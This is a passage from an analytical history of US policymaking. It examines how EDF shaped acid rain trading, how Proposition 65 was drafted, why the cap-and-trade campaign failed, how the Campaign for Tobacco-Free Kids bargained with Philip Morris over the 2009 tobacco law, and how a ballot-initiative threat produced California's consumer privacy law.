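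Goffman had meanwhile moved from EDF to the Senate committee's staff. A seminar biography, the Environmental Law Institute's *Joseph Goffman*, credits him with being "chiefly responsible" for developing and drafting Title IV there in 1989 and 1990. He then spent a year at EPA overseeing the rules for allowance trading, and worked at EDF again from 1992 to 2004. Such biographies flatter their subjects, and Kete, McLean and Porter's team had shaped the design before the bill reached the Senate. But if the claim is even half right, the person who did most to turn EDF's idea into law did so while answering to senators rather than EDF's board. His moves also gave EDF an ally at each stage, which its coal industry opponents had reason to resent.

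Congress itself wrote the part of the title that moved the most money, the formula for sharing out allowances worth about $2 billion a year. The six dirtiest states could draw on a bonus pool for plants that installed scrubbers. One Senate amendment changed a cutoff date from 1986 to 1985 to help two Wisconsin utilities. Goffman helped insert a clause that shrank everyone's share if the allocations exceeded the cap, which they did by about 10 percent. Neither house voted specifically on the allocations, and senators and administration officials had negotiated the compromise Senate bill behind closed doors. So the public had two years to argue about trading but little chance to see who would get the allowances.

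The design helped because it gave each side something. Environmental groups got a ten-million-ton cut in emissions and a cap, companies got to choose their own methods, and western coal states got customers for their coal. The House passed its bill by 401 to 21 and the Senate by 89 to 11. Former Bush officials told a Harvard workshop in 2011 that the trading program could not have passed Congress without EDF's credibility as an environmental group.

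Despite EDF's credibility, it is hard to see the group as the voice of environmentalists, because most of them opposed it. Other members of the Clean Air Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, debated a motion to censure EDF for talking to Republicans and backing a market in pollution. The chair of the Sierra Club told Heinz that trading was immoral because it created a right to pollute. Heinz answered that companies had always had that right and would now have to pay for it. This was not quite true, because the law gave away nearly all the allowances for free. Opponents eventually accepted the bill because it cut emissions by the tonnage they had demanded.

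EDF also benefited from pressure it had not created alone. Krupp recalled that environmentalists turned up wherever the candidates campaigned in 1988 to ask what they would do about dying lakes. George Mitchell of Maine, a state hit hard by acid rain, had just replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Voters and the change of leadership had made some law likely before experts settled its form.

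### What the program achieved, and who checked

Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the plants generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. The program covered the largest polluters from 1995 and nearly all coal plants from 2000, and emissions reached its long-term target of 8.95 million tons in 2007. Costs were far below forecasts. In 1990 EPA expected the program to cost $6.1 billion a year even with trading. By 1998, a research body funded by the power industry had put the cost at $1.7 billion a year, and the think tank Resources for the Future had put it at $1.1 billion. Forecasters had expected allowances to cost $350 to $1,000 a ton, but in 1997 EDF reported trades at $62 to $170.

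Part of the saving was luck. After Congress deregulated the railroads in 1980, freight rates for low-sulfur coal from Wyoming fell by about half, so many plants could cut emissions by switching to it. But a law requiring a scrubber at every plant would have kept them from complying this way. Estimates of how much the program saved compared with conventional regulation range from 15 to 90 percent, partly because each study uses a different hypothetical law as its baseline.

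The program's designers meant to protect lakes and forests, but its largest benefit was to human health. Sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that damage people's lungs, so cutting it also improved health. LaCount, Haeuber and colleagues, who work at EPA, call the health gains an unanticipated side benefit in *Reducing power sector emissions under the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (2020). Estimates of the value of these gains vary but are around $50 billion a year by 2010, many times the program's cost. The forecast behind the law badly underestimated the benefits, and better knowledge would have justified a lower cap.

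Curtis Moore, a former Republican counsel to the Senate environment committee, complained that people had widely applauded emissions trading but almost never analyzed it critically. Moore's *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (2004) argues that the program had done little for the lakes it was meant to help, since 41 percent of those in the Adirondacks were still acidic. It also argues that trading had let pollution rise in some places. Citing a consultants' report, Moore wrote that 252 of 600 power plants had increased their emissions, which led to between 4,800 and 5,600 premature deaths in 2001. Moore attributed any savings to the modest cap, since "it costs less to do less," and argued that plants had no reason to cut more than their allowances required or to invest in cleaner ways of generating power.

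These charges vary in strength. The lakes recovered slowly because acidified soil recovers slowly, and a scrubber mandate would have met the same delay. The death toll is a serious matter for the people near those plants, but it leaves out the lives saved near plants that cut their emissions, and Chan and colleagues found no evidence that trading had created significant "hot spots" of concentrated pollution. The evidence on innovation modestly favors the program. Scrubbers became cheaper and better, and plants learned to burn blends of coal that engineers had thought impractical. Many companies also cut emissions more than the law required in the early years because they could save the spare allowances.

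Moore was right that the country would need deeper cuts. Congress had fixed the cap in the statute and given EPA no power to lower it. When the George W. Bush administration tried to tighten it by regulation in 2005, a federal court ruled against the plan. The replacement rules did not use the 1990 allowances, and the price of those allowances fell to almost nothing. The later decline in emissions, to 0.60 million tons in 2024 according to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025), therefore owes much more to other rules than to the market that EDF helped design. Coal plants emitted 18 percent more sulfur dioxide in 2025 than in 2024, according to EPA data reported in Reilly's *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (2026).

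His complaint about the lack of scrutiny also has some merit, because the program's designers did much of the early evaluation. Dudek and Goffman helped write EDF's own assessment, *From Obstacle to Opportunity* (2000), whose subtitle described trading as "delivering cleaner air." Two Heinz family charities were partners in the Pittsburgh study, which describes the program's success as resounding. Independent economists reached broadly similar conclusions about cost, so the praise was mostly deserved. But legislators who wanted to copy the program elsewhere heard about it largely from people whose reputations were tied to it.

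### Proposition 65: a law with no negotiation

Two years before the walk in New York, David Roe and other environmental lawyers had written a very different kind of law, California's Proposition 65, the Safe Drinking Water and Toxic Enforcement Act of 1986. It was a ballot initiative, which goes to a popular vote after its backers collect enough signatures, and about 63 percent of voters approved it.

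Proposition 65 requires California to publish a list, now about 900 entries long, of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it exposes anyone to a listed chemical, and it may not release one into a source of drinking water. The drafters' most original choice was to reverse the burden of proof. Regulators normally have to show that a chemical is dangerous at a given dose before they can restrict it. Under Proposition 65, a business that wants to skip the warning has to show that the exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, that means no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. This gave industry a reason to want official safety thresholds quickly, whereas it had previously benefited from delay.

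The drafters also distrusted the state to enforce the law, so they included a private right of action. Anyone can send a business a notice of violation and then sue if no public prosecutor takes up the case within 60 days. Penalties run up to $2,500 per violation per day, and the person who sued keeps a quarter of them. The court can also order the business to pay that person's lawyers.

Most of the complaints are about this clause. A small number of law firms and the organizations they represent bring many of the cases, and businesses usually settle because that costs less than proving an exposure is safe. In 2018 the state attorney general's office recorded more than 800 private settlements worth about $35 million in total, and roughly three-quarters of the money went to lawyers' fees and costs. In 2013 Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat, called for changes to stop "shake-down" lawsuits.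 In 2018, in a long case over acrylamide, a chemical that forms when coffee beans are roasted, a judge ruled that sellers including Starbucks had failed to justify leaving out a cancer warning. State regulators exempted coffee the next year.

Defenders reply that the warnings are the least important result. Manufacturers would often rather remove a listed chemical than print the word "cancer" on a package, and since few make a separate product for California, the change reaches the whole country. This is plausible, and well-known examples include the removal of lead from dishes and calcium supplements. But a company that quietly changes a recipe leaves no public record, so the benefits are much harder to count than the settlements.

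Millions of voters approved Proposition 65 directly, unlike the acid rain title. But the initiative process gave opponents no chance to fix the text in committee, including the clause on lawyers' fees, and voters could only accept or reject the whole. Afterward, the legislature could amend it only by a two-thirds vote, and only to further its purposes. Lawmakers have since made private enforcers report their settlements and certify that they consulted an expert before suing, and they have given small businesses time to correct some missing signs. The basic incentive to sue remains. Mistakes in a law tend to last when its drafters expect no bargaining. Other groups have used ballot measures as a threat to make legislators act, with more negotiation over the wording.

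### The climate bill and Skocpol's critique

The acid rain program's reputation made it the model for climate policy. In theory, trading suits carbon dioxide better than sulfur dioxide, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so trading cannot create hot spots. In 2007 EDF, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other environmental groups joined companies including General Electric, DuPont and Duke Energy in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). In January 2009 the partnership published a detailed blueprint for a national cap-and-trade law, and Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey drew heavily on it for the bill they released that spring. For example, the blueprint called for emissions in 2020 to be 14 to 20 percent below their 2005 level, and the bill that passed the House required 17 percent.

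The House approved the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats against. The sponsors knew that in the Senate it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice by which a minority blocks a vote. When senators released their own draft that autumn, the Environmental Defense Fund's legislative director welcomed it in *Kerry-Boxer Draft Marks Beginning of Senate Climate Change Negotiations* as a starting point for a law that "can win 60 votes." Three companies, including BP, left USCAP in early 2010, and in July the Senate's Democratic leaders gave up without holding a vote.

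In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the strategy. She argued that USCAP's members were repeating the approach of 1990: they assumed that if big companies and big environmental groups agreed on a design, enough moderate Republicans would follow. But Republican voters and activists had turned against climate policy around 2007, and from 2009 the Tea Party movement threatened to unseat Republicans who compromised. The executives who negotiated the design could not protect a senator in a primary. The environmental groups had spent heavily on advertising and on polls to find the right message, and had few local organizations that could press a wavering member of Congress at home.

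Skocpol's main evidence is a comparison with President Obama's health reform, which the same Congress passed in the same recession and under the same Senate rules. The reform's supporters had built Health Care for America Now, a coalition with organizers in most states, which kept pushing when the insiders' negotiations stalled. She also thought the climate bill's design made organizing difficult. The bill ran to more than 1,400 pages, and its most visible beneficiaries were companies that would receive free allowances. She preferred "cap and dividend," under which the government would sell the allowances and divide the money equally among citizens, so that ordinary people would have something to defend.

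Some defenders of the strategy blame the economy. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, and opponents called the bill an energy tax. Others blame the filibuster, without which the sponsors would have needed only 50 senators and the vice president. Chan and colleagues mainly blame polarization, and describe cap-and-trade as "collateral damage" in a wider ideological fight. Some participants in their workshop also thought the bill lost support because it would have auctioned 15 percent of the allowances at first and more later, whereas nearly all the acid rain allowances had been free. These participants wanted companies to receive more of the allowances' value, whereas Skocpol wanted it to go to households.

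The health care comparison weakens the first two replies, because health reform faced the same recession and the same rules. But the comparison is imperfect, because Democrats had wanted health reform for decades and largely agreed on it, while climate policy divided them by region, as acid rain had. Health reform also went first, passing the Senate in December 2009 with exactly 60 votes. A month later, Democrats lost one of those seats in a special election in Massachusetts. Even a well-organized climate campaign might have failed to persuade a Democratic senator from a coal state.

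Polarization is a better explanation, and Skocpol accepts most of it. She disagrees about what the groups should have done once they could see it happening, and here she has the better case. USCAP had money, expertise and a tested design, which was more than EDF brought to the White House in 1989. But it lacked a Republican president who had campaigned on the issue and voters who asked about dying lakes at every campaign stop, and its members had no other plan for winning votes when the companies' support won so few.

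## Negotiating the text with the regulated company: the 2009 tobacco law

The environmental groups in USCAP bargained with companies without getting a law, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a nonprofit that started work in 1996, got one after bargaining with Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette maker. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had tried to regulate them without Congress and lost in court. But the Campaign had settled parts of the text with the company in private, and some of its old allies never accepted the result.

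### The 1997 settlement

In the 1990s, 41 states sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In June 1997 the state attorneys general announced a proposed national settlement. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2008) sets out its terms. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept FDA regulation and pay fines if teenage smoking did not fall on schedule. In return, the settlement would end the state suits and all class actions, rule out punitive damages for past conduct and cap the industry's annual damages payments. Only Congress could grant that protection, so the settlement needed a statute.

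Matthew Myers, the Campaign's general counsel, had helped negotiate the health provisions. He testified in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Matthew L. Myers* that the attorneys general and the White House had asked him to take part. He said he had made clear that he was not negotiating for the health groups, because he had not asked their permission. In the FRONTLINE interview *Matthew Myers*, he added that the heads of several large health charities joined a conference call after the first meeting and hoped he would continue while they decided whether to send anyone else.

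When news of the talks broke, most tobacco control advocates thought it simply wrong for one of their organizations to negotiate in secret with the industry, according to Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998). Some correctly predicted that outsiders would take Myers's presence as the movement's approval. Two rival coalitions formed. The Campaign organized ENACT, which included the American Cancer Society and the American Medical Association and was willing to consider some legal protection for the industry, depending on the rest of a bill. Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which had more than 350 member groups and very little money, opposed any special protection. Bloch helped run Save Lives and Daynard had represented people suing the industry, but their article gives the other side's reasons fairly.

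Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) recounts that protesters picketed the Campaign with fliers that showed Myers's face under the word "wanted" and suggested that his group expected to make millions from the settlement. The proposal set aside $500 million a year for antismoking advertising, to be run by an independent nonprofit. Myers told FRONTLINE that he had written the clause himself and that the Campaign would not take any of the money. That answers the charge of profiteering, but it is still awkward that an advocate in private negotiations drafted a clause describing an organization much like his own.

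Senator John McCain's bill to enact the settlement raised the price to $516 billion and cut back the companies' legal protection. The companies spent $40 million on advertising against it, and in June 1998 it fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Most of the states then settled for about $206 billion, with no new power for FDA. The agency had issued a rule in 1996 that limited the sale and marketing of cigarettes to minors, on the theory that a cigarette is a drug-delivery device. In March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4, holding that Congress had never given FDA authority over tobacco. Health groups now needed a new law from Congress, where the industry had defeated McCain's bill.

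### Why Philip Morris wanted a regulator

Within months of the McCain bill's defeat, lawyers at Philip Morris were arguing for federal regulation. In October 1998 Mark Berlind wrote a 23-page memo comparing cigarettes to guns, alcohol and gambling, which the government regulates but does not ban. The Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call obtained the memo and traced the company's change of mind in a 2004 investigation, *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot*.

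Philip Morris supported FDA regulation partly to improve its image. It had begun a public relations campaign to present itself as responsible, and a consultant advised its lobbyists in 2001 that supporting FDA regulation would set it apart from competitors who were likely to fight it. Regulation could also benefit the company by making cigarettes seem safer. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reports that in the company's own market research, 63 percent of people felt that FDA regulation would lead the public to believe cigarettes can be safe.

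Lawsuits were another motive. The company argued in a 1998 paper that reasonable regulation would let adults accept the inherent risks of smoking, while the government took on the job of keeping them informed. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) interprets this, with good reason, as a plan to move legal responsibility from the company to the state. The industry had used the 1965 warning labels this way, telling juries that smokers had known the danger.

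Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes. Limits on advertising would make it hard for smaller companies to win over Marlboro smokers, and R.J. Reynolds called the legislation the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." The evidence that Philip Morris supported the legislation to protect its market share comes mostly from rivals, but their fear of losing the ability to compete was reasonable. The Congressional Research Service (2004) found that R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard also accepted FDA regulation in principle and objected mainly to being put at a competitive disadvantage.

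The company's support had a limit. In a March 2001 paper, it rejected any power to ban cigarettes or to cut their tar and nicotine so far that adults would not want to smoke them.

### The talks in Senator DeWine's office

The Campaign had watched tobacco bills fail for years. Scott Ballin, a former American Heart Association official whom Philip Morris had approached in 2001, told Roll Call that many advocates wanted a perfect bill and that anyone who held out for one would never get it. Myers, by then the Campaign's president, came to a similar view.

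Senator Judd Gregg tried to broker a compromise in 2003, but the talks collapsed that autumn. Philip Morris blamed a last-minute demand that FDA have the power to ban cigarettes. Myers called this completely false in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry* (2003). He said the health groups had offered wording that let only Congress impose a ban, but objected to vaguer language in the same clause that companies could have used to challenge an FDA order to remove harmful substances. The groups also objected to provisions that would have weakened the 1996 youth marketing rule and stopped states and cities from restricting local advertising.

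Senator Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, quietly restarted the negotiations. His aide Abby Kral pressed Philip Morris, the Campaign and other health organizations to agree on a text. Few antismoking officials would deal with the company directly, but representatives of the Campaign spoke with its lobbyists several times and met them at least once, without telling their allies. Neither side wanted to telephone the other, so intermediaries set up the calls. Meanwhile, the Justice Department was suing Philip Morris and other companies for racketeering, a case in which Myers later testified for the government.

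In May 2004 DeWine and Senator Edward Kennedy, with Representatives Tom Davis and Henry Waxman, introduced a bill that both the Campaign and Philip Morris enthusiastically endorsed. William Corr, the Campaign's executive director, insisted that Philip Morris had moved and his side had not. He was right about Philip Morris. Earlier bills that met the industry's concerns had forbidden FDA to make cigarettes "unacceptable for adult consumption" and let it restrict advertising only to reduce smoking by minors. The 2004 bill dropped both limits and let FDA act to protect the whole population. But the Campaign had also given ground. It had argued for unrestricted authority, including the power to eliminate harmful and addictive components, and it accepted a bill that withheld some of that authority.

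The Senate voted 78 to 15 to attach the bill to a corporate tax law, together with a $10 billion buyout for tobacco farmers, but House negotiators removed the FDA provisions. The sponsors tried again in 2005 and 2007. In July 2008 the House passed a version by 326 to 102, over the objections of the George W. Bush administration. Both chambers passed the final Act in June 2009, the Senate by 79 to 17 and the House by 307 to 97, and President Obama signed it on June 22. The table lists the main trades.

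| Subject | What health groups gained | What the Act withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of cigarettes | FDA may order less nicotine and fewer harmful substances | Only Congress may ban cigarettes or require zero nicotine |
| Flavors | A ban on strawberry, chocolate and similar flavors | Menthol stays legal unless FDA acts against it |
| Marketing | FDA's 1996 youth rule returns; states may limit where, when and how companies advertise | States may not regulate what advertisements say |
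| State law | States may restrict or ban tobacco sales | States may not set their own product standards |
| New products | FDA must review them before sale | Products on the market by February 15, 2007 escape that review |
| Scientific advice | A 12-member committee advises FDA | Three nonvoting seats go to manufacturers and growers |

### Who wrote it

In November 2008 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two letters that disagreed about who had written the bill. Joel Nitzkin, of the American Association of Public Health Physicians, wrote that Myers and Berlind had negotiated it to secure Philip Morris's support. Allan Brandt, a Harvard historian of smoking, replied that this was wrong and that the bill was the work of Kennedy and DeWine. Michael Siegel, a Boston University tobacco researcher, quoted both letters in *Anti-Smoking Advocates Re-Writing History to Support FDA Tobacco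 Legislation* (2008) and accused Brandt of erasing an ugly episode.

Siegel was right about the talks, since Myers and Corr had both confirmed them to Roll Call. He was also right that the bill then before Congress was essentially the 2004 text, since Redhead and Burrows describe the 2007 version, as introduced, as nearly identical to it. A week later, in *Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids Admits to Negotiating FDA Legislation with Philip Morris* (2008), Siegel presented the Campaign's 2003 press release as a confession. The release was weaker evidence because it concerned Gregg's failed talks, not the ones that produced the bill.

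Brandt was right that senators ran the process, and much of the text was older than either round of talks. The McCain bill would have created a new chapter of the food and drug law for tobacco, using language that Senator Bill Frist adapted in 1998 from FDA's existing rules for drugs and medical devices. Kennedy's 2002 bill copied those provisions almost exactly, and the 2004 bill kept the same structure. Congressional Research Service analysts credit lawmakers with balancing the health groups against Philip Morris over months of negotiation. So the two organizations bargained over the clauses that had stopped earlier versions, rather than drafting the bill from scratch, and each could make the bill much harder to pass by walking away.

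Nitzkin went further in 2009, telling Democracy Now!'s *Up in Smoke* that Philip Morris had in effect written the law and that the Campaign's negotiators did not understand the science of tobacco. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the demands the company gave up, and the second with Myers's record. He had run the Federal Trade Commission's tobacco program in 1980 and 1981 and had worked on nearly every federal tobacco bill after that.

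Siegel's complaint about representation is more persuasive. He argued that the Campaign had appointed itself to speak for the whole movement and had shut out groups from the communities of color that menthol marketing affected most. Even the Campaign's own members had not agreed to the bargain. It counted more than 130 organizations as members in 2005, among them the American Lung Association, whose vice president for national policy had told Roll Call that there was "just no benefit" to working with Philip Morris. The members had no chance to object while the Campaign was negotiating, because they did not know about the bargain.

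Myers testified that the Campaign's largest funders had been the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the American Cancer Society and the heart association, and that it had about 50 employees and a budget of roughly $14 million a year. Critics said little about these donors. In 1997 they instead attacked money the Campaign might receive in the future. A decade later Siegel said that other groups were afraid to speak out, partly because the Campaign controlled so much of the movement's funding. If he was right, the Campaign's budget affected debate within the movement more than it affected Congress.

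### The case against the compromise

The most careful critics were Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, who published their objections weeks after the Act passed. Stanton Glantz, of the University of California, San Francisco, had made thousands of secret industry documents public, and Sharon Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case. They praised several parts of the Act, including larger warnings and the restoration of states' power over advertising. They also thought the industry gained little lasting benefit from the provision that only Congress could impose a ban or require zero nicotine, though Roll Call had treated this as the Campaign's main concession.

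Glantz and colleagues concluded from the history of tobacco regulation that companies accept a short-term loss when it protects them for decades. In 1965 Congress required warning labels and, in exchange, stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising. In 1970 health advocates worked with the companies to take cigarette commercials off television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to carry free antismoking messages in reply, which had influenced people more than the commercials had. By contrast, health groups won smoke-free airliners by fighting the industry together.

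They expected the same from the 2009 Act. Before setting a product standard, FDA would have to consider whether the standard was technically achievable and whether it would create a black market, and each requirement gave companies grounds to sue. Industry representatives would sit on the advisory committee, although a federal judge had found in 2006 that the companies had used seats on an earlier government panel to frustrate its research. The terms dated from a time when Republicans controlled Washington, and the Campaign and its allies had not reopened them after the 2008 election.

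The Campaign replied that refusing to compromise had produced nothing for a decade. In the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *President Obama Delivers Historic Victory for America's Kids and Health over Tobacco* (2009), Myers called the Act the strongest action the federal government had ever taken against tobacco. Michael Pertschuk, a former Federal Trade Commission chairman and a friend of Myers, had already written a book blaming the movement's divisions for the loss of the 1997 opportunity. He also faulted Myers for keeping important advocates uninformed, which helped create the suspicion that hurt Myers.

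In the final Senate vote, the Act got 19 more votes than it needed to overcome a filibuster, so it could probably have survived losing some senators over a menthol ban or the removal of the industry's committee seats. But nobody knows how many senators would have withdrawn their support if Philip Morris had switched sides, and the McCain bill had failed by three votes after an industry advertising campaign. There was therefore a strong case for bargaining in 2004 but a much weaker one for keeping every term in 2009.

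### What happened after 2009

Some provisions that Congress wrote into the Act itself worked at once. The ban on candy and fruit flavors took effect within months, and in 2010 companies had to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "mild." The provisions that left the decision to FDA have done much worse.

FDA chose nine graphic warnings for cigarette packages in 2011, and a federal appeals court struck them down the next year for violating the companies' freedom of speech. Health groups including the Campaign then had to sue FDA to make it try again. It finished a new set of 11 in March 2020, and the companies went back to court and won repeated delays, as *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts. A Texas judge blocked the new warnings in 2022, an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2024, and the same judge blocked them again on other grounds in January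 2025. Glantz and colleagues had predicted years of litigation, but the obstacle here was the First Amendment, which a tougher bill would also have faced.

The clearest drawback of the compromise was its treatment of menthol. About 70 percent of the cigarettes that Black Americans smoked were menthol, but the Act left FDA to decide whether to ban them, with advice from the new committee. In March 2011 the committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. Lorillard, whose main brand was the menthol cigarette Newport, had already sued with R.J. Reynolds. The companies argued that three of the committee's scientists had conflicts of interest because they had consulted for drug companies that sold products for quitting smoking and had testified as paid experts against tobacco companies.

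In July 2014 Judge Richard Leon agreed with the companies, ordered FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred the agency from using the menthol report. In January 2016 an appeals court reversed him, holding that the companies had no standing to sue because they had not shown that the scientists' presence had harmed them or was about to. It did not decide whether the scientists had conflicts of interest. Glantz and colleagues had worried about the industry's seats on the committee, but the companies did more damage by suing over the scientists' appointments.

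FDA finally proposed a menthol ban in 2022. The Biden administration put it off as the 2024 election approached, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. Some states ended sales of menthol cigarettes themselves, Massachusetts in 2020 and California in 2022. R.J. Reynolds argued that the Act preempted such laws, but a federal appeals court disagreed because the Act leaves sales to the states. The preemption clause has therefore done less harm than critics feared, although a state still can't require cigarettes with less nicotine.

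The nicotine clause also did little harm. Although the law bars FDA from requiring zero nicotine, the agency was able to propose in January 2025 that nicotine in cigarettes be cut by about 95 percent, to a level at which they would be minimally addictive. The proposal came late, more than 15 years after Congress granted the power and in the last days of an administration. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) lists comments that it filed on the proposal in August 2025.

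In federal surveys, the share of adults who smoked cigarettes fell from 20.6 percent in 2009 to 9.9 percent in 2024, about twice as fast as in the 12 years before the Act. Among high school students, it fell from about 17 percent to under 2 percent. These figures count against Nitzkin's prediction that the Act would do more harm than good on teenage smoking. They do not show that the Act caused the drop, since its strongest powers went unused, the federal cigarette tax had risen by 62 cents a pack in April 2009, and many smokers switched to e-cigarettes. Marlboro did not get the predicted monopoly either, and Philip Morris's share of the cigarette market slipped from about half to about 46 percent by 2024.

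The main dispute is now over how FDA reviews new products. The Act covered cigarettes and smokeless tobacco immediately, but FDA did not extend its rules to e-cigarettes until 2016, and by 2019 more than a quarter of high school students were vaping. The share has since fallen to about 8 percent. FDA has rejected applications for millions of flavored products and authorized only a few dozen e-cigarettes, but shops kept selling unauthorized ones. In August 2026 the Justice Department made a decision that, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, weakens FDA's ability to fine those shops. The next month FDA said it was considering changes to how it reviews new products, and the Campaign urged it not to lower its scientific standards.

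## Forcing a law: privacy in California and Illinois

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids bargained with Philip Morris because the company could help block any bill it disliked. In California, a drafter with enough money to collect signatures can have the stronger bargaining position instead. If legislators refuse the drafter's text, it goes to the voters, and companies that could have blocked it quietly in committee have to fight it in public. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer with no background in privacy, used this method in 2018 to get the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States.

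### How a ballot initiative works as a threat

The backers of a proposed statute in California have 180 days to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Officials must certify the signatures at least 131 days before the general election. If voters approve the measure, the state constitution bars the legislature from amending or repealing it without another popular vote, unless the measure allows changes, as SCOCAblog's *How California Lives with Two Legislatures* explains. Drafters who allow changes usually require a two-thirds vote of the legislature, as Proposition 65's did, according to Micheli's *Vote requirements for the Legislature to amend voter-approved ballot measures*. Legislators therefore risk losing control of a whole subject when an initiative on it passes.

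Until 2015, backers could not easily use that risk to bargain, because they could not withdraw an initiative after submitting their signatures to the counties. A 2014 law let them withdraw it until 131 days before the election, in late June. Senator Darrell Steinberg, who wrote the law, said it would allow "reasoned compromise" between the legislature and an initiative's backers. Fox and Hounds Daily's *The Legislature Nose-to-Nose with Ballot Initiatives* (2018) reports that nobody used the new process until 2018.

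Both sides may prefer a deal to a campaign. Suppose an initiative would cost an industry $100 million and be worth the same amount to its backers. Both sides think it has a 60 percent chance of passing, and each would spend $10 million on the campaign. The industry then expects to lose $70 million by fighting, and the backers expect to gain $50 million, so both would be better off with a bill that moves $60 million from the industry to the backers. If the initiative had only a 20 percent chance, the industry would accept no bill costing it more than $30 million, so the backers' leverage depends on how likely voters are to pass the measure.

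The example leaves out that a deal turns the measure into an ordinary statute, which legislators can weaken by majority vote the next year, after the backers have withdrawn their initiative. Backers still make such deals. Ballotpedia News counted six qualified initiatives withdrawn in 2024, the most since the 2014 law, some of them after agreements with the governor and legislature.

### The 2018 deal

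Mactaggart became interested in privacy after a Google engineer told him at a party that Americans would be alarmed by how much the company knew about them. He and Rick Arney, a friend who worked in finance, came up with the idea for a ballot initiative while walking in their neighborhood. In 2016 they brought in Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer who had worked for the CIA and the House Intelligence Committee. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credits her with most of the work on the first draft. The group also hired a lawyer and consulted Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law professor at Berkeley. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, then fixed technical problems during the three weeks the state allows for revisions. He recalled in The Markup's *Tech on the Ballot* (2020) that he made some of the edits in a national park.

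Mactaggart remembers Ross's part as smaller. He told Jezebel's *How a Woman Disappears From the History Books* that she was a paid employee working on his idea. He also said that she was originally the official proponent because a multimillionaire's name would have drawn attention, and the group wanted a few more months before its opponents attacked. The state's June 2018 notice on the measure names both of them (California Secretary of State, 2018), so voters could have learned of Mactaggart's role before November. But the companies the measure would regulate did not know at first whom they were facing, as the group had intended.

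Mactaggart spent $3.2 million, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*. The signatures cost $1.63 million, or $4.46 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. This was a small sum for a credible threat against some of the world's richest companies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and others raised $2.15 million to oppose the measure. Some of the opposition faded after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

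The legislature had let a privacy bill stall in 2017 under pressure from technology companies. Senator Robert Hertzberg, the former speaker who had once made lobbyists fill in forms about recycled bills, then worked with Assemblyman Ed Chau on a substitute for the initiative. They started from its text and asked companies what they would change and what would make them leave the talks. The legislature sent drafts to Mactaggart, and he and his lawyer marked what they would accept. He did not negotiate with the companies himself.

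The initiative became eligible for the ballot on June 25, three days before the deadline to withdraw it. Bollag (2018) reported in *California lawmakers advance last-minute data privacy bill* that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the substitute, Assembly Bill 375, on June 26 while acknowledging that it would need changes. On June 28 both houses passed the bill unanimously, Governor Jerry Brown signed it, and the group withdrew its initiative. The bill became the California Consumer Privacy Act.

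Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has been the sharpest critic of this process. Goldman (2020) wrote in *Californians* that legislators had a week to pass 10,000 words that satisfied one private citizen, so "Mactaggart functionally had more veto power than the governor." He also wrote, incorrectly, that the legislature held no hearings; the Judiciary Committee took up the bill and voted on it. Hertzberg responded to the complaint about haste by saying the negotiations had lasted months. Hoofnagle dismissed much of the criticism as coming from Washington lawyers who resented not having a seat at the table.

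These replies address the speed better than the secrecy. Hertzberg and Chau chose whom to include in the months of bargaining by email, and everyone else had about a week to read the text. The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of support than it looks. Hoofnagle explained that legislative leaders had promised amendments, so members could vote yes and still tell the companies that the law needed fixing.

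### What the substitute weakened

The Act kept the initiative's central rights, which let people learn what data a company has collected about them and stop the company from selling it. It also added a right to have data deleted. The table lists what the initiative's backers gave up.

| Subject | 2018 initiative | California Consumer Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by consumers | For any violation, at $1,000 each | Only after certain data breaches |
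| Price of privacy | Same price and service for people who refuse to let a company sell their data | Companies may vary price or service according to the data they receive |
| Meaning of "sale" | Includes sharing data for another company's commercial purposes | Narrower, leaving much sharing in dispute |
| Time to correct a violation | None | 30 days before any fine |
| Later amendments | Only on the terms that protect voter-approved laws | By majority vote |

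Mactaggart told IAPP that many industry representatives had said they could live with most of the text but hated the private right of action. He gave it up in exchange for enforcement by the attorney general, and said he preferred the final Act to his own initiative.

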